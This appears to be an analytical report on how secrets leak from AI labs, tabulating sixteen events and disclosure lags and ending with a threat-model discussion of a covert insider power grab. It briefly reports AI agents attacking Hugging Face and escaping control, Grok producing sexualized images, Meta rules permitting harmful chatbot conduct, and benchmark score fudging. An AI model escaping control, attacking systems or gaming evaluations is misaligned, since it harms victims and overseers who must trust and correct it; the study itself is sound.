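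The complete emails from Dean and Gebru did not settle the argument over the paper's review. Dean wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before their deadline, although Google requires two weeks, and that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began it, and had heard nothing useful from them in two months. Her manager would only read her the criticisms from a confidential document, without telling her who had written them. Both accounts of the review could be true, because Gebru could have told the policy staff early and the final draft could still have been submitted late.

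They also disagreed about whether she was fired. Dean said she had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, such as naming everyone consulted about the paper, and that Google had accepted her resignation. The email that Platformer printed doesn't include that threat, so it must have been in another message, which readers couldn't check.

Google wouldn't comment on Gebru's departure but referred reporters to Dean's leaked email, according to Kahn (2020) in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to*. The leaked email thus served as a press statement that the company didn't have to issue. On 9 December, Sundar Pichai promised staff in a memo that he would investigate how Gebru had left, and Axios obtained the memo the same day. By then more than 2,200 Google employees had signed a letter of protest.

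Google's control over its researchers' papers became news again on 1 April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to the summary in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), some papers now had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals to publish. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* highlighted the claim that DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look weak, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

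The story is well supported because seven people are unlikely to have imagined an embargo, though a scientist whose paper the company has blocked may be too quick to suspect a commercial motive. The lag between the rule change and the press report is hard to state, because companies usually tighten such rules in steps. The rules are also hard to keep secret, because every researcher who wants to publish has to learn them and outsiders can notice that a lab is putting out fewer important papers.

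On 16 May 2024, a letter objecting to military work began circulating inside Google DeepMind. Its signatories wanted the lab's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud services, cut off their access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a new body to prevent them from using it. Nearly 200 people signed, about 5 per cent of the staff. TIME revealed the letter that August, after seeing a copy and talking to five people who knew about it.

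An April TIME story had helped to prompt the letter. DeepMind's employees learned from it that Google had a contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to Israel's defence ministry, part of a larger Israeli deal called Project Nimbus. Google had said that Nimbus was not "directed at" highly sensitive or classified military work. The letter pointed out that this didn't deny that the technology enabled violence or surveillance, and one signer called the statement "specifically unspecific". Despite this criticism, Google gave TIME much the same statement.

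The letter took a long time to leak, even though hundreds of people had seen it and an executive had answered a question about it at a staff meeting in June. It expressed the belief that DeepMind's leaders shared the concerns it raised, and people who expect their bosses to agree with them have little reason to call a reporter. By August, TIME's sources said they had received "no meaningful response" and were increasingly frustrated.

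### Google's Pentagon deal

By 2026 the dispute had become public. In 2025, Google had removed from its website a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The Information's *Google and Pentagon Discuss Classified AI Deal as Company Rebuilds Military Ties* revealed that the company was negotiating the use of its Gemini models on classified military networks. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal.

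Google signed anyway, at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Information reported the deal almost at once, and Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) is time-stamped 12:07 a.m. The first-report lag for the signing was therefore a matter of hours, and the press had reported the negotiations before there was a deal.

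This leak may not have come from Google. The Information's source could have worked for either Google or the Pentagon, and a Pentagon official confirmed the deal to Bloomberg.

Google's staff knew less about the Pentagon deal than people who followed the news. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company never clearly said it was negotiating or had signed a deal, and that many colleagues still hadn't heard of it a week later. An internal memo about "responsible AI" and military partnerships didn't explicitly mention the deal. In public, Google said it was proud to be part of a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

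Much of the contract also came out. It allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. It says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but experts told Nolan that nothing obliges the Pentagon to comply. Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, criticized these terms on X under his own name while he still worked there. His colleague Andreas Kirsch called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

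Turner resigned in June and a month later published a very long account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. It covers his attempts to win over Jeff Dean at lunch, to contact the chief executive directly and to get managers to consider contract terms he had drafted himself. He says senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon. The account gives only his side, but it names the people he approached, so they can contradict him. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) covers the case of a Google director who also quit in June over the contracts.

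Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using up sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October. She sent a farewell letter to colleagues and put it on a website. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes from it. The BBC reported that other staff had left or were about to, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

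Some of the reporting was imprecise. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) suggests in its headline that the London staff held a ballot, but the vote was among existing members of one union, 98 per cent of whom backed a request for recognition. If Google granted the request, the union would represent about 1,000 people, most of whom hadn't voted. Google pointed this out, and Fortune updated the story. In August Nolan wrote that employees signed their open letter after the deal, but in May she had written that they signed it when news of a likely deal leaked.

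### Anthropic

The two best-documented leaks from Anthropic are both messages that Dario Amodei wrote to his staff.

In July 2025 Amodei told Anthropic staff on Slack that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED published the message about a day later. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money the year before, and Amodei admitted that the new plan would probably enrich dictators. "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote, as quoted in Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. He added that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) described the plan as an ethical reversal.

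The leak was accurate. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's next funding round that September, so the public would have learned of the investment within about two months anyway. But a press release would not have included Amodei's admission that he was uncomfortable with it.

His second message did far more damage. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's deadline passed on Friday 27 February without an agreement. President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary said he would label the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

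Within hours Amodei sent his staff a 1,600-word message. Sherwood News reported that he told them Anthropic was in trouble partly because it hadn't given Trump "dictator-style praise", while Altman had (*Amodei told staff that Anthropic was targeted for lack of “dictator-style praise”*). Nolan (2026) reported that he also called OpenAI's staff "gullible" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies" (*Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*).

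On 4 March 2026, The Information published details of a memo that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had written five days earlier. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, apologized the next day for the memo's tone and said it didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". He also wrote that Anthropic had neither leaked it nor asked anyone else to. That is believable, because the leak hurt the company at a bad time. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) reported that it put Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon in jeopardy.

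The leak can't have caused the original decision to blacklist Anthropic, because the defence secretary announced that decision before Amodei began writing the memo. But the Pentagon sent no formal notice for several days, and its official letter arrived on 4 March, the day the memo leaked. The leak may have ended the Pentagon's hesitation, or the letter may already have been on its way.

The apology may have been partly public relations, and the memo closer to what Amodei really thinks, since he didn't expect the Pentagon to read it. But in the memo he was also trying to convince anxious employees that their company was in the right. OpenAI later admitted that its deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and renegotiated some of the terms. This supports his view that the deal's protections were weak, though not his claim that Altman was lying.

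Less is public about what Anthropic's leaders say to each other. Claude Mythos became known through an unsecured data store (Fortune, 2026), and Jacob Coxon's resignation revealed opinions rather than documents. Curi reported that researchers had complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. If so, people inside Anthropic presumably argued a good deal that spring, but very little of it has become public.

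### Meta

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's internal rules for its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, make up medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Global News, which carried the Reuters story, reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

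Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and it removed them after Reuters began asking questions. That explanation is hard to accept because several departments had approved the document. They might each have skimmed a long document and missed the same lines, but that would mean Meta's review process was very weak. The document showed that Meta's rules allowed chatbots to behave this way, but not how often they did.

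The first-report lag is unknown because nobody outside Meta could say how long the rules had been in force. US senator Josh Hawley tried to find out. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), he demanded every version of the document by 19 September and asked who had approved it. He could ask for the document by name because of the leak.

Reuters didn't find this by luck. The Pulitzer Prizes honored two of its reporters for a series on Meta. The prize page, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, also lists a story from that November, based on other internal documents, about how much Meta expected to earn from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Reporters who have covered one company for years know whom to call and are known to potential sources.

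The dispute over Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in April 2025, began with public information. Meta advertised Llama 4's high rank on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots without knowing which is which. But it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta had mentioned this in small print, and outside researchers noticed within days. An anonymous online post, supposedly by an employee, made the much more serious accusation that managers had wanted to mix test questions into the training data. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets.

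Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, gave his account to the Financial Times in January 2026, soon after he left the company and about nine months after Llama 4's release. He said the results "were fudged a little bit", that the team had used different models for different tests to get better scores, and that Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. His account supports the milder complaint, which outsiders had already worked out, but not the anonymous accusation. The main thing he added was Zuckerberg's reaction, which only an insider could have described. LeCun hadn't run the Llama 4 team, and he had reason to be unkind because he was starting a company based on the idea that models like Llama are a dead end.

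Meta has also tried harder than most companies to scare employees out of leaking. At a staff meeting in late January 2025, Zuckerberg complained that everything he said leaked and told employees he would be less open with them. After those remarks leaked, Guy Rosen, the head of information security, warned staff in a memo that Meta would fire people who passed on confidential information. The Verge soon obtained the memo. A few weeks later, Meta told The Verge that it had fired about 20 employees for leaking.

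### xAI

The leaks about working conditions at xAI in 2025 came mostly from the workers who train its chatbot, Grok, by writing and grading answers. In July, xAI told them to install software that tracks the websites and programs they use, in some cases on their own computers. Business Insider saw the instructions and an internal discussion in which employees objected, and reported on both within days. That month it also reported that in April xAI had asked more than 200 of these workers to film their faces so that Grok could learn to read expressions. Some had refused because they worried about what the company might do with the recordings.

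These workers have much less bargaining power than a researcher whom every lab wants to hire. But the rules affected them personally, hundreds of them had the same written instructions, and US law gives ordinary employees some protection when they discuss their working conditions. A reporter could also easily check the story by asking a second worker for the same message.

The most serious reports came in early 2026. Since late December, people had been using Grok to turn photographs of real women, and of some children, into sexualized images, which it posted publicly on X. In January CNN reported, citing an anonymous source, that Musk had long disliked limits on what Grok could produce and, at a meeting some weeks earlier, had objected to restrictions on its image generator. Three members of xAI's small safety team had left. In February, a former employee told The Verge that safety was a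 "dead org" at xAI.

xAI was answering press inquiries at the time with an automatic message that accused the traditional media of lying. Musk wrote on X that safety was everyone's job and didn't need a separate department. He didn't address what he had said at the meeting. The sources' account is plausible because Musk had often boasted that Grok had fewer restrictions than its competitors, but nobody has published a record of the meeting, and objecting to restrictions in general is not the same as approving those particular images.

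The press first reported the meeting only weeks after it happened, largely because the harm was public. Anyone could see the pictures, so reporters knew what to ask, and former employees strongly wanted to avoid blame. If the safety team had lost the same argument over something users never saw, the dispute might still be secret.

xAI has also lost many of its founders. Counting Musk, there were twelve in 2023. Half had gone by the middle of February 2026, two of them in the same week, and more followed that spring. They mostly announced their own exits on X, so there is no lag to measure for the departures. The reasons are another matter, since the posts tended to thank Musk and look forward to new projects. A founder may hold valuable shares in the company and has to consider whether annoying its owner is worthwhile.

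### Does OpenAI leak more?

More leaks from OpenAI have made the news than from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The number of stories depends partly on how many secrets a company has and how many people are trying to uncover them, so OpenAI's higher count doesn't necessarily mean that secrets are less safe there.

Lawsuits, like the fights over control, explain why outsiders have better documents about OpenAI than about other labs, but they do little to explain why its secrets leak. Reporters learned about the exit agreements, the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power and the 2023 hack without relying on lawsuits. Meta has also faced many lawsuits.

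The Pentagon deals of 2026 suggest how much attention matters, because several companies made nearly the same kind of agreement within a few months. OpenAI's led to dissent among its staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Google's seemed, on the available evidence, to give the government more freedom, so it should have drawn the strongest reaction if outsiders were responding only to the terms. Yet Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Nolan it was disappointing that Google's deal had attracted less public discussion and less debate inside the company. xAI's attracted less still.

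This comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI signed two months before Google, on the day the government punished Anthropic for refusing, and by April the story was no longer new. But xAI's abandonment of its public benefit status sat in a public register for over a year, which also suggests that some companies' affairs stay obscure because nobody looks.

Factions seem to matter at least as much. DeepMind's employees apparently kept quiet for almost four years about a plan to separate from Google, which most of them presumably supported. Their 2024 letter about military work took three months to reach TIME. By 2026 they were attacking the Pentagon deal on X within days. Over those years, Google was making it harder to leak. A former employee who had resigned over an earlier military project told Nolan that Google responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal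 social network. But more people at DeepMind came to disagree with the leadership, and they had less hope of persuading it. Press interest in AI also grew enormously after ChatGPT, so factions don't explain all of the change.

Anthropic had few known internal disputes before 2026, and until then little leaked from it apart from Amodei's messages. That fits too, although we would see the same thing if the company were unusually good at hiding its disputes.

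Google and Meta have far more former employees than OpenAI does, so the number of former employees doesn't fully explain why more has leaked from OpenAI. It probably matters more that some of OpenAI's former employees left angry and that several went on to run competitors. Yet xAI has lost most of its founding team, and far less detail has come out about it than about Altman, so even a bitter or disappointed founder doesn't always talk.

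Weak secrecy at OpenAI is the least supported explanation. The company limited who could read internal messages, investigated leaks as early as 2020, fired people for them and, until 2024, threatened to take back departing employees' equity. Nobody has shown that the other labs were stricter. OpenAI employees may still talk more freely in informal settings, such as parties in San Francisco, but outsiders have no good way to measure that.

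The effects of press attention and internal factions are very hard to separate, because a public fight makes editors assign more reporters, and the losers then have more people to call. Separating them would require a list of comparable disputes at each company, including those that never leaked, and only the companies could supply it. My best guess is that OpenAI has produced more stories because it has had more fights and a larger audience for them.

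### Messages to the whole staff

Leaks of what chief executives write or say to all their staff can be compared fairly directly, because they happen at every company. The press usually finds out quickly. Pichai's memo about Gebru leaked in a few hours, Amodei's message on the Gulf in about a day and his memo about the Pentagon in five days. Zuckerberg's complaint about leaks and OpenAI's company meeting of July 2024 also came out within days. On this evidence, OpenAI is no leakier than the other companies.

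These cases are weak evidence about secrets that only a few people hold. Meta had more than 70,000 employees when it fired about 20 for leaking, or roughly one in 3,500. If the true number of leakers was ten times as high, a message to 3,000 people would reach about eight or nine of them. A randomly chosen group of five would include a leaker less than 2 per cent of the time.

Executives choose people they trust for their inner circles, which lowers the risk of a leak, but a shocking secret gives each of those people a much stronger reason to talk than a memo about fundraising does. A source is also easier to find among five suspects than among thousands of recipients, who can each hope to stay anonymous.

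Executives know their messages may leak. Amodei may be more careful about insulting a competitor on Slack again, and Zuckerberg told his employees that he would share less with them. Messages to staff will keep leaking, but they will reveal less as leaders learn to write them like press releases.

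## How quickly and how fully did these events come out?

A message to a lab's whole staff usually leaks within a week. Many other secrets lasted months or years, so the average time to disclosure depends heavily on which events are included and the date from which each delay is measured.

### When to start the clock

For an event that lasted years, the delay in the table below starts at the first step that somebody can date and that a newspaper could have printed as news. Private doubts don't count. Neither does the day the event ended, because by then people may have been hiding it for years.

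The board's plan to remove Altman stayed secret for about three weeks, counting from late October 2023, by which time the directors were seriously discussing a dismissal. At least three other starting dates are possible, and they give lags of between one day and more than thirteen months. The latest is 16 November, when four directors signed the document ending Altman's employment, the day before they announced it. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his own concerns for about a year before the removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Field quotes a list of complaints about Altman's management that Murati wrote on 30 September 2022 and apparently shared with him. These two earlier dates are too early to mark the start of a plan, because Sutskever had not yet acted on his concerns and Murati's list asked Altman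 to manage better, not to leave.

The rule makes the most difference for DeepMind's plan to separate from Google. Under the rule, the press took 47 months to find out, counting from 2017, when staff reportedly heard of the plan. Counting from the end of the talks, which The Verge and Singh both date to late April 2021, it took under four weeks.

Where sources give only the year of an event, this report measures the delay from 1 July, which could be wrong by up to six months. Smaller disagreements between sources about dates hardly matter. For example, Business Insider dated Vox's first story on OpenAI's exit agreements to a Saturday, but Willison (2024) had already quoted it on Friday, 17 May.

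Documents here include internal records, sworn testimony and accounts that a company publishes about itself, but not a spokesperson's brief confirmation. The earliest document on the board's plan is the transcript of Sutskever's deposition, from about November 2025. The New Yorker's investigation, which drew on his memos, came out on 6 April 2026, according to Semafor. Using that date instead would add about five months to the delay.

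Several well-known cases are missing because outsiders can't date them. Nobody outside Meta knows how long its chatbot rules had been in force when Reuters published them, and outsiders can't date the abilities of Orion, Mythos and Astra either. Other cases are missing because nobody was hiding them. Hassabis and Pichai told DeepMind's staff about Hassabis's new role at the end of a working day in London, Fortune (2026) reported, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) appeared the same day. Including a few announcements like that would pull any average delay toward zero. Axios also mentioned an earlier "groundswell of pushback" from employees, which would be a better entry but has no clear starting date.

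### Sixteen events

A question mark means the number of people who knew is a guess. The last column lists which of three things the first report got right, as far as later evidence shows: the basic fact, the people responsible and the reason.

| Event | Date | In the know | First public report (lag) | First documents or testimony (lag) | Route | First report right about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
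| *Control disputes* | | | | | | |
| Musk's bid to control OpenAI | September 2017 | at least 7 | 24 March 2023 (67 months) | March 2024 (78 months) | anonymous sources, then lawsuit | fact, people |
| DeepMind's plan to separate from Google | 2017 | hundreds | 21 May 2021 (47 months) | none (over 113 months) | anonymous sources | fact, people |
| The split that produced Anthropic | end of December 2020 | dozens? | late May 2021 (5 months) | November 2025 (58 months) | anonymous sources, then lawsuit | fact, people |
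| The board's plan to remove Altman | late October 2023 | 5 and some lawyers | 17 November 2023 (3 weeks) | November 2025 (24 months) | announcement, then lawsuit | fact, reason |
| *Milestones* | | | | | | |
| OpenAI's Q* project | about October 2023 | dozens? | 22 November 2023 (5 weeks) | 12 September 2024 (11 months) | anonymous sources, then launch | fact |
| OpenAI tells staff it is near human-level problem-solving | 9 July 2024 | over 1,000 | July 2024 (days) | July 2024 (days) | leak from a staff meeting | fact, people, reason |
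| *Exit terms* | | | | | | |
| OpenAI's threat to vested equity | 2019 | hundreds | 17 May 2024 (59 months) | 22 May 2024 (59 months) | former employees, leaked contracts | fact |
| *Safety disputes* | | | | | | |
| Superalignment's missing computing power | autumn 2023 | about 25, and executives | 17 May 2024 (8 months) | none (over 38 months) | signed posts, then anonymous sources | fact |
| One-week safety test of GPT-4o | May 2024 | dozens? | July 2024 (2 months) | none (over 30 months) | anonymous sources | fact, people, reason |
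| DeepMind staff's letter on military work | 16 May 2024 | hundreds | August 2024 (3 months) | August 2024 (3 months) | leaked letter | fact, people, reason |
| Amodei's memo on the Pentagon | 27 February 2026 | a few thousand | 4 March 2026 (5 days) | 4 March 2026 (5 days) | leaked message | fact, people, reason |
| OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff | 1 October 2026 | unknown | 1 October 2026 (same day) | 8 October 2026 (7 days) | anonymous sources, then signed letter | fact, people |
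| *Incidents* | | | | | | |
| Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India | late 2022 | unknown | June 2024 (18 months) | none (about 48 months) | former employee | fact, people |
| Theft from OpenAI's internal forum | April 2023, when staff were told | 400 to 500 | 4 July 2024 (15 months) | none (over 43 months) | anonymous sources | fact |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | unknown | 16 July 2026 (5 days) | 21 July 2026 (10 days) | victim's announcement, then OpenAI's | fact |
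| OpenAI agents' escape in September | 19 or 20 September 2026 | unknown | by 26 September 2026 (about 6 days) | by 26 September 2026 (about 6 days) | OpenAI's announcement | fact, people |

Two rows show how the months are counted. Shivon Zilis's message about Musk's demand for a majority of the equity is dated 4 September 2017, and Semafor reported his bid on 24 March 2023. The gap is 66 months and 20 days, which rounds up to 67 months. OpenAI published its first batch of emails in March 2024, 78 months after the message.

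OpenAI told its staff about the theft from its forum in April 2023, and the New York Times reported it about 15 months later, on 4 July 2024. The theft happened a little before staff were told, so the full delay was slightly longer. No document had come out by early December 2026, more than 43 months after OpenAI told its staff.

### The medians

The median is the middle value when the lags are sorted, or the average of the two middle values if the number of lags is even. It suits this data better than the mean, which a few very long lags would dominate.

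| Kind | Events | Median first-report lag (range) | Median documentation lag (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control disputes | 4 | 26 months (3 weeks to 67 months) | 68 months (24 to over 113 months) |
| Milestones | 2 | 3 weeks (days to 5 weeks) | 5 to 6 months (days to 11 months) |
| Exit terms | 1 | 59 months | 59 months |
| Safety disputes | 5 | 2 months (same day to 8 months) | 3 months (5 days to over 38 months) |
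| Incidents | 4 | 8 months (5 days to 18 months) | 22 months or more (6 days to about 48 months) |
| All | 16 | 2.5 months (same day to 67 months) | 27 to 41 months (days to over 113 months) |

The overall median documentation lag is a range because five events have no documents yet. It would be 27 months if documents about all five came out tomorrow and 41 months if none ever did.

Some of these medians are far from any actual lag. The median for incidents is about eight months, but two came out within a week and the other two took more than a year. The median first-report lag for control disputes is 26 months, which falls in a wide gap between 5 and 47 months. It also depends on the dating rule. If DeepMind's plan were dated from the end of the talks, that median would drop to about 3 months, while the overall median would drop only from 2.5 months to about 1.6.

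Control disputes and safety disputes probably do differ in how quickly they became public, since even the slowest safety dispute came out within eight months. Two milestones and one set of exit terms are too few to generalize from.

Among the events that came out quickly, the September 2026 escape of OpenAI's AI agents stands out because the company reported it itself. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the escape to the previous weekend and adds that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. In 2023, OpenAI said nothing publicly about the theft from its forum. The company may have become more open since then, but by September 2026 senators and outside researchers were already asking about other escapes, and the pause in training would have been hard to hide for long.

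### What first reports get wrong

The first report got the fact right in all sixteen cases, the people in ten and the reason in five.

The perfect score on facts is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the table includes only events that later evidence supports. A story about something that never happened couldn't appear in it. Reuters' report of a letter warning OpenAI's board about Q* may have been such a story, but the table counts only the Q* project, which was real. Some reports held up despite a denial, which is better evidence of accuracy. When Kokotajlo and other insiders went to the New York Times in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found their charges thin. The only specific charge, about Microsoft's use of GPT-4, held up even though Microsoft at first denied it.

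When first reports got the people involved wrong, it was mostly by omission. The board's announcement didn't mention Murati's part in Altman's removal, and Leike's posts didn't name the managers who had turned down his team. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. Vox's first article on the exit agreements didn't establish which executives had approved the terms, and people were still arguing about Altman's role almost a year later. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, had filed a three-page court declaration accusing Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known. Markov had gone to work for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration can't prove what Altman knew, but he was willing to make the accusation in court under his own name.

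First reports failed most often in explaining why an event happened. In four cases they gave a reason that was wrong or seriously incomplete, or gave none because the reporters didn't know it. Albergotti (2023), who broke the story of Musk's bid in Semafor, wrote that the dispute between Musk and OpenAI had little to do with its for-profit status. Emails that came out later showed that the dispute began in negotiations over a for-profit company. Albergotti was closer to the truth when he wrote that it was about ego and power.

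In the other seven cases, outsiders still can't judge the reason, so the first report may have been right. Forlini, for example, collected explanations of the October dismissals from OpenAI and all three researchers and found "nothing concrete".

Altman's removal is a borderline case. The board said he hadn't been consistently candid, which counts as right because later testimony supports it. No director gave the public an example until Toner's interview of 28 May 2024, covered by Fortune (2024), more than six months after his removal. If a reason needs at least one example to count as right, the score drops to four out of sixteen.

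Reasons are harder to report than facts because a source can see a decision without knowing the reason for it. The people who do know often have an interest in giving a different one. A document can show when a board voted, but each director may have voted for a different reason, and even an honest director may misremember that reason two years later.

### Do secrets come out sooner if more people know them?

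Twelve of the events have a usable estimate of how many people knew. Fewer than a hundred people probably knew about each of six events: Musk's bid, the Anthropic split, the board's plan, Q*, the missing computing power and the GPT-4o tests. Musk's bid belongs in this group even if everyone at OpenAI knew, since emails the company published show it was planning for only 80 staff by January 2018. Hundreds or thousands knew about each of the other six.

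The median lag was 3.5 months for events known to smaller groups and 9 months for those known to larger ones, so these events don't support the idea that a secret comes out sooner simply because more people know it. They also aren't evidence that large groups keep secrets better, because with six events on each side a single case can reverse the result. Without the exit agreements, the median for the larger groups would be 3 months.

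The content of the secret seems to matter more. Among the events that hundreds or thousands of people knew about, Amodei's memo, the news from OpenAI's staff meeting and the DeepMind letter reached the press within about three months. The forum theft, DeepMind's plan and the exit agreements took at least 15 months. A memo or a letter is easy to forward, and its text largely proves the story. An employee who had heard about the theft at a meeting could offer a reporter only a recollection, which somebody else would have had to confirm.

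In three cases at OpenAI, the number of people who knew about an event was a poor guide to how quickly it became public. The board's plan, known to five insiders and their lawyers, became public after three weeks. The theft became public after 15 months, although at least 400 people had probably known about it since April 2023, the date that Carrier Management (2024) and Fortune (2024) both give. The exit agreements, which hundreds had seen, took almost five years to become public. Multiplying people by time gives more than 6,000 person-months of knowledge before the theft became public, and fewer than four for the board's plan.

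The five insiders' secret lasted three weeks because they then revealed the plan by carrying it out, so the short time doesn't show that they were the worst at keeping quiet. Musk's bid suggests that a small group can keep a secret much longer. Albergotti wrote that the story hadn't been easy to get, partly because many people in the industry were afraid of Musk.

### Why lags seem to shrink toward 2026

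The more recent events were first reported sooner. The median lag before the first report was 53 months for the four events from 2017 to 2020, 2.5 months for the eight from 2022 to 2024, and 5 days for the four from 2026. This drop does not by itself show that the labs have become much worse at keeping secrets.

Two biases could produce most of this decline even if nothing had changed. Suppose the labs acquire five new secrets every January. One comes out after a month, one after a year, one after three years, one after five, and one never does. The true median delay is three years for every year's secrets.

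Suppose someone counts the secrets that have become public by early December 2026. Four of the secrets from January 2019 have come out, with a median lag of two years. Only two from January 2024 have come out, because the one that takes three years won't come out for another month. The median lag for those two is six and a half months. Only one secret from January 2026 has come out, after a lag of one month.

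The count gives a delay of two years instead of three for 2019 because one secret is still hidden and can't be counted. This bias affects every period, and waiting won't remove it. The delay later falls from two years to one month because a recent secret can be in the data only if it came out quickly. Waiting does fix this second bias, but a fair comparison of 2026 with 2019 won't be possible until the early 2030s.

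The table has the same problem. By 5 December 2026, an event from late September could have a lag of eleven weeks at most. If a lab had introduced a contract like OpenAI's exit agreement in January 2022 and it had stayed hidden for as long, it would only be coming out now. Some of the fall in lag may still be real, since more reporters cover the labs and more employees are willing to criticize them, but the four quick cases from 2026 are almost no evidence for it.

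The hidden events also probably make 2.5 months too short an estimate for all secrets of this kind, though nobody can say by how much. If outsiders have missed as many events as the table contains, and all of those stay secret, more than half of all events, known and hidden, would have a lag of at least 67 months. The delays for individual events are more reliable, because missing cases can't change them.

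The choice of events also matters, because the sample was picked by hand from well-known cases with usable dates. Thirteen of the sixteen concern OpenAI, and none concerns Meta or xAI. Removing any single event leaves the overall median time to first report at two or three months, but adding different events changes it far more. The median falls from 2.5 months to 3 weeks if the sample includes five other events that came out within days: Pichai's memo about Gebru, Amodei's message about Gulf investment, Google's signing of its Pentagon deal, Zuckerberg's complaint about leaks and xAI's monitoring instructions.

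## Would a covert power grab by a lab's insiders leak too?

Nobody has exposed a covert power grab at an AI lab, so the sixteen events don't include one. Either no insiders have tried, or those who did hid it well. The only way to judge whether such a plot would leak is to reason from other kinds of secrets, most of them less serious.

Some people who study the risk put it fairly high. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, members of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group guess that there is a 2 to 20 per cent chance of a lab's chief executive using AI to become dictator, assuming that AI doesn't first take over by itself. A skeptic can answer that the other people at the lab would give the plot away:

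1. Insiders who want to seize power need a lot of help. Somebody has to alter the AI models, somebody has to keep the changes out of the records, and in the end soldiers or officials have to go along.
2. The helpers would work out what they were helping with.
3. Lab employees talk to reporters, even about a rushed safety test or a memo that insults a competitor.
4. At least one helper would therefore talk, and the public would find out.

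This is a good argument about large plots, but whether it also applies to small ones depends on how quickly the risk of a leak falls as the group shrinks.

### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

The simplest model assumes that each person who knows a secret independently keeps it with the same probability, p. If n people know, the secret survives with probability p to the power n. Conjecture, an AI company, used this model to explain why it lists by name everyone who knows about a secret project. It calculated the probabilities for 30 people, and the same formula gives those for five.

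| Chance that each person keeps quiet | Secret survives among 30 people | Secret survives among 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | 21% | 77% |
| 90% | 4% | 59% |

If each person has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the secret, the chance that five people all keep it is 77 per cent (0.95^5). So five plotters may be likely to keep a secret even if 30 would probably fail. Five insiders knew of the plan to remove Altman.

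Conjecture also points out that a secret is harder to keep for ten years than for a month, but its formula doesn't account for this. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) added time to the model to test popular theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He used three real scandals to estimate how often participants expose a conspiracy. These were mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic tests at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 exposures per million participants per year. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more soon become untenable.

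Grimes deliberately made conspirators look better at keeping secrets than they probably are. For instance, he counted all 30,000 NSA staff as knowing about the surveillance program, though most of them presumably didn't.

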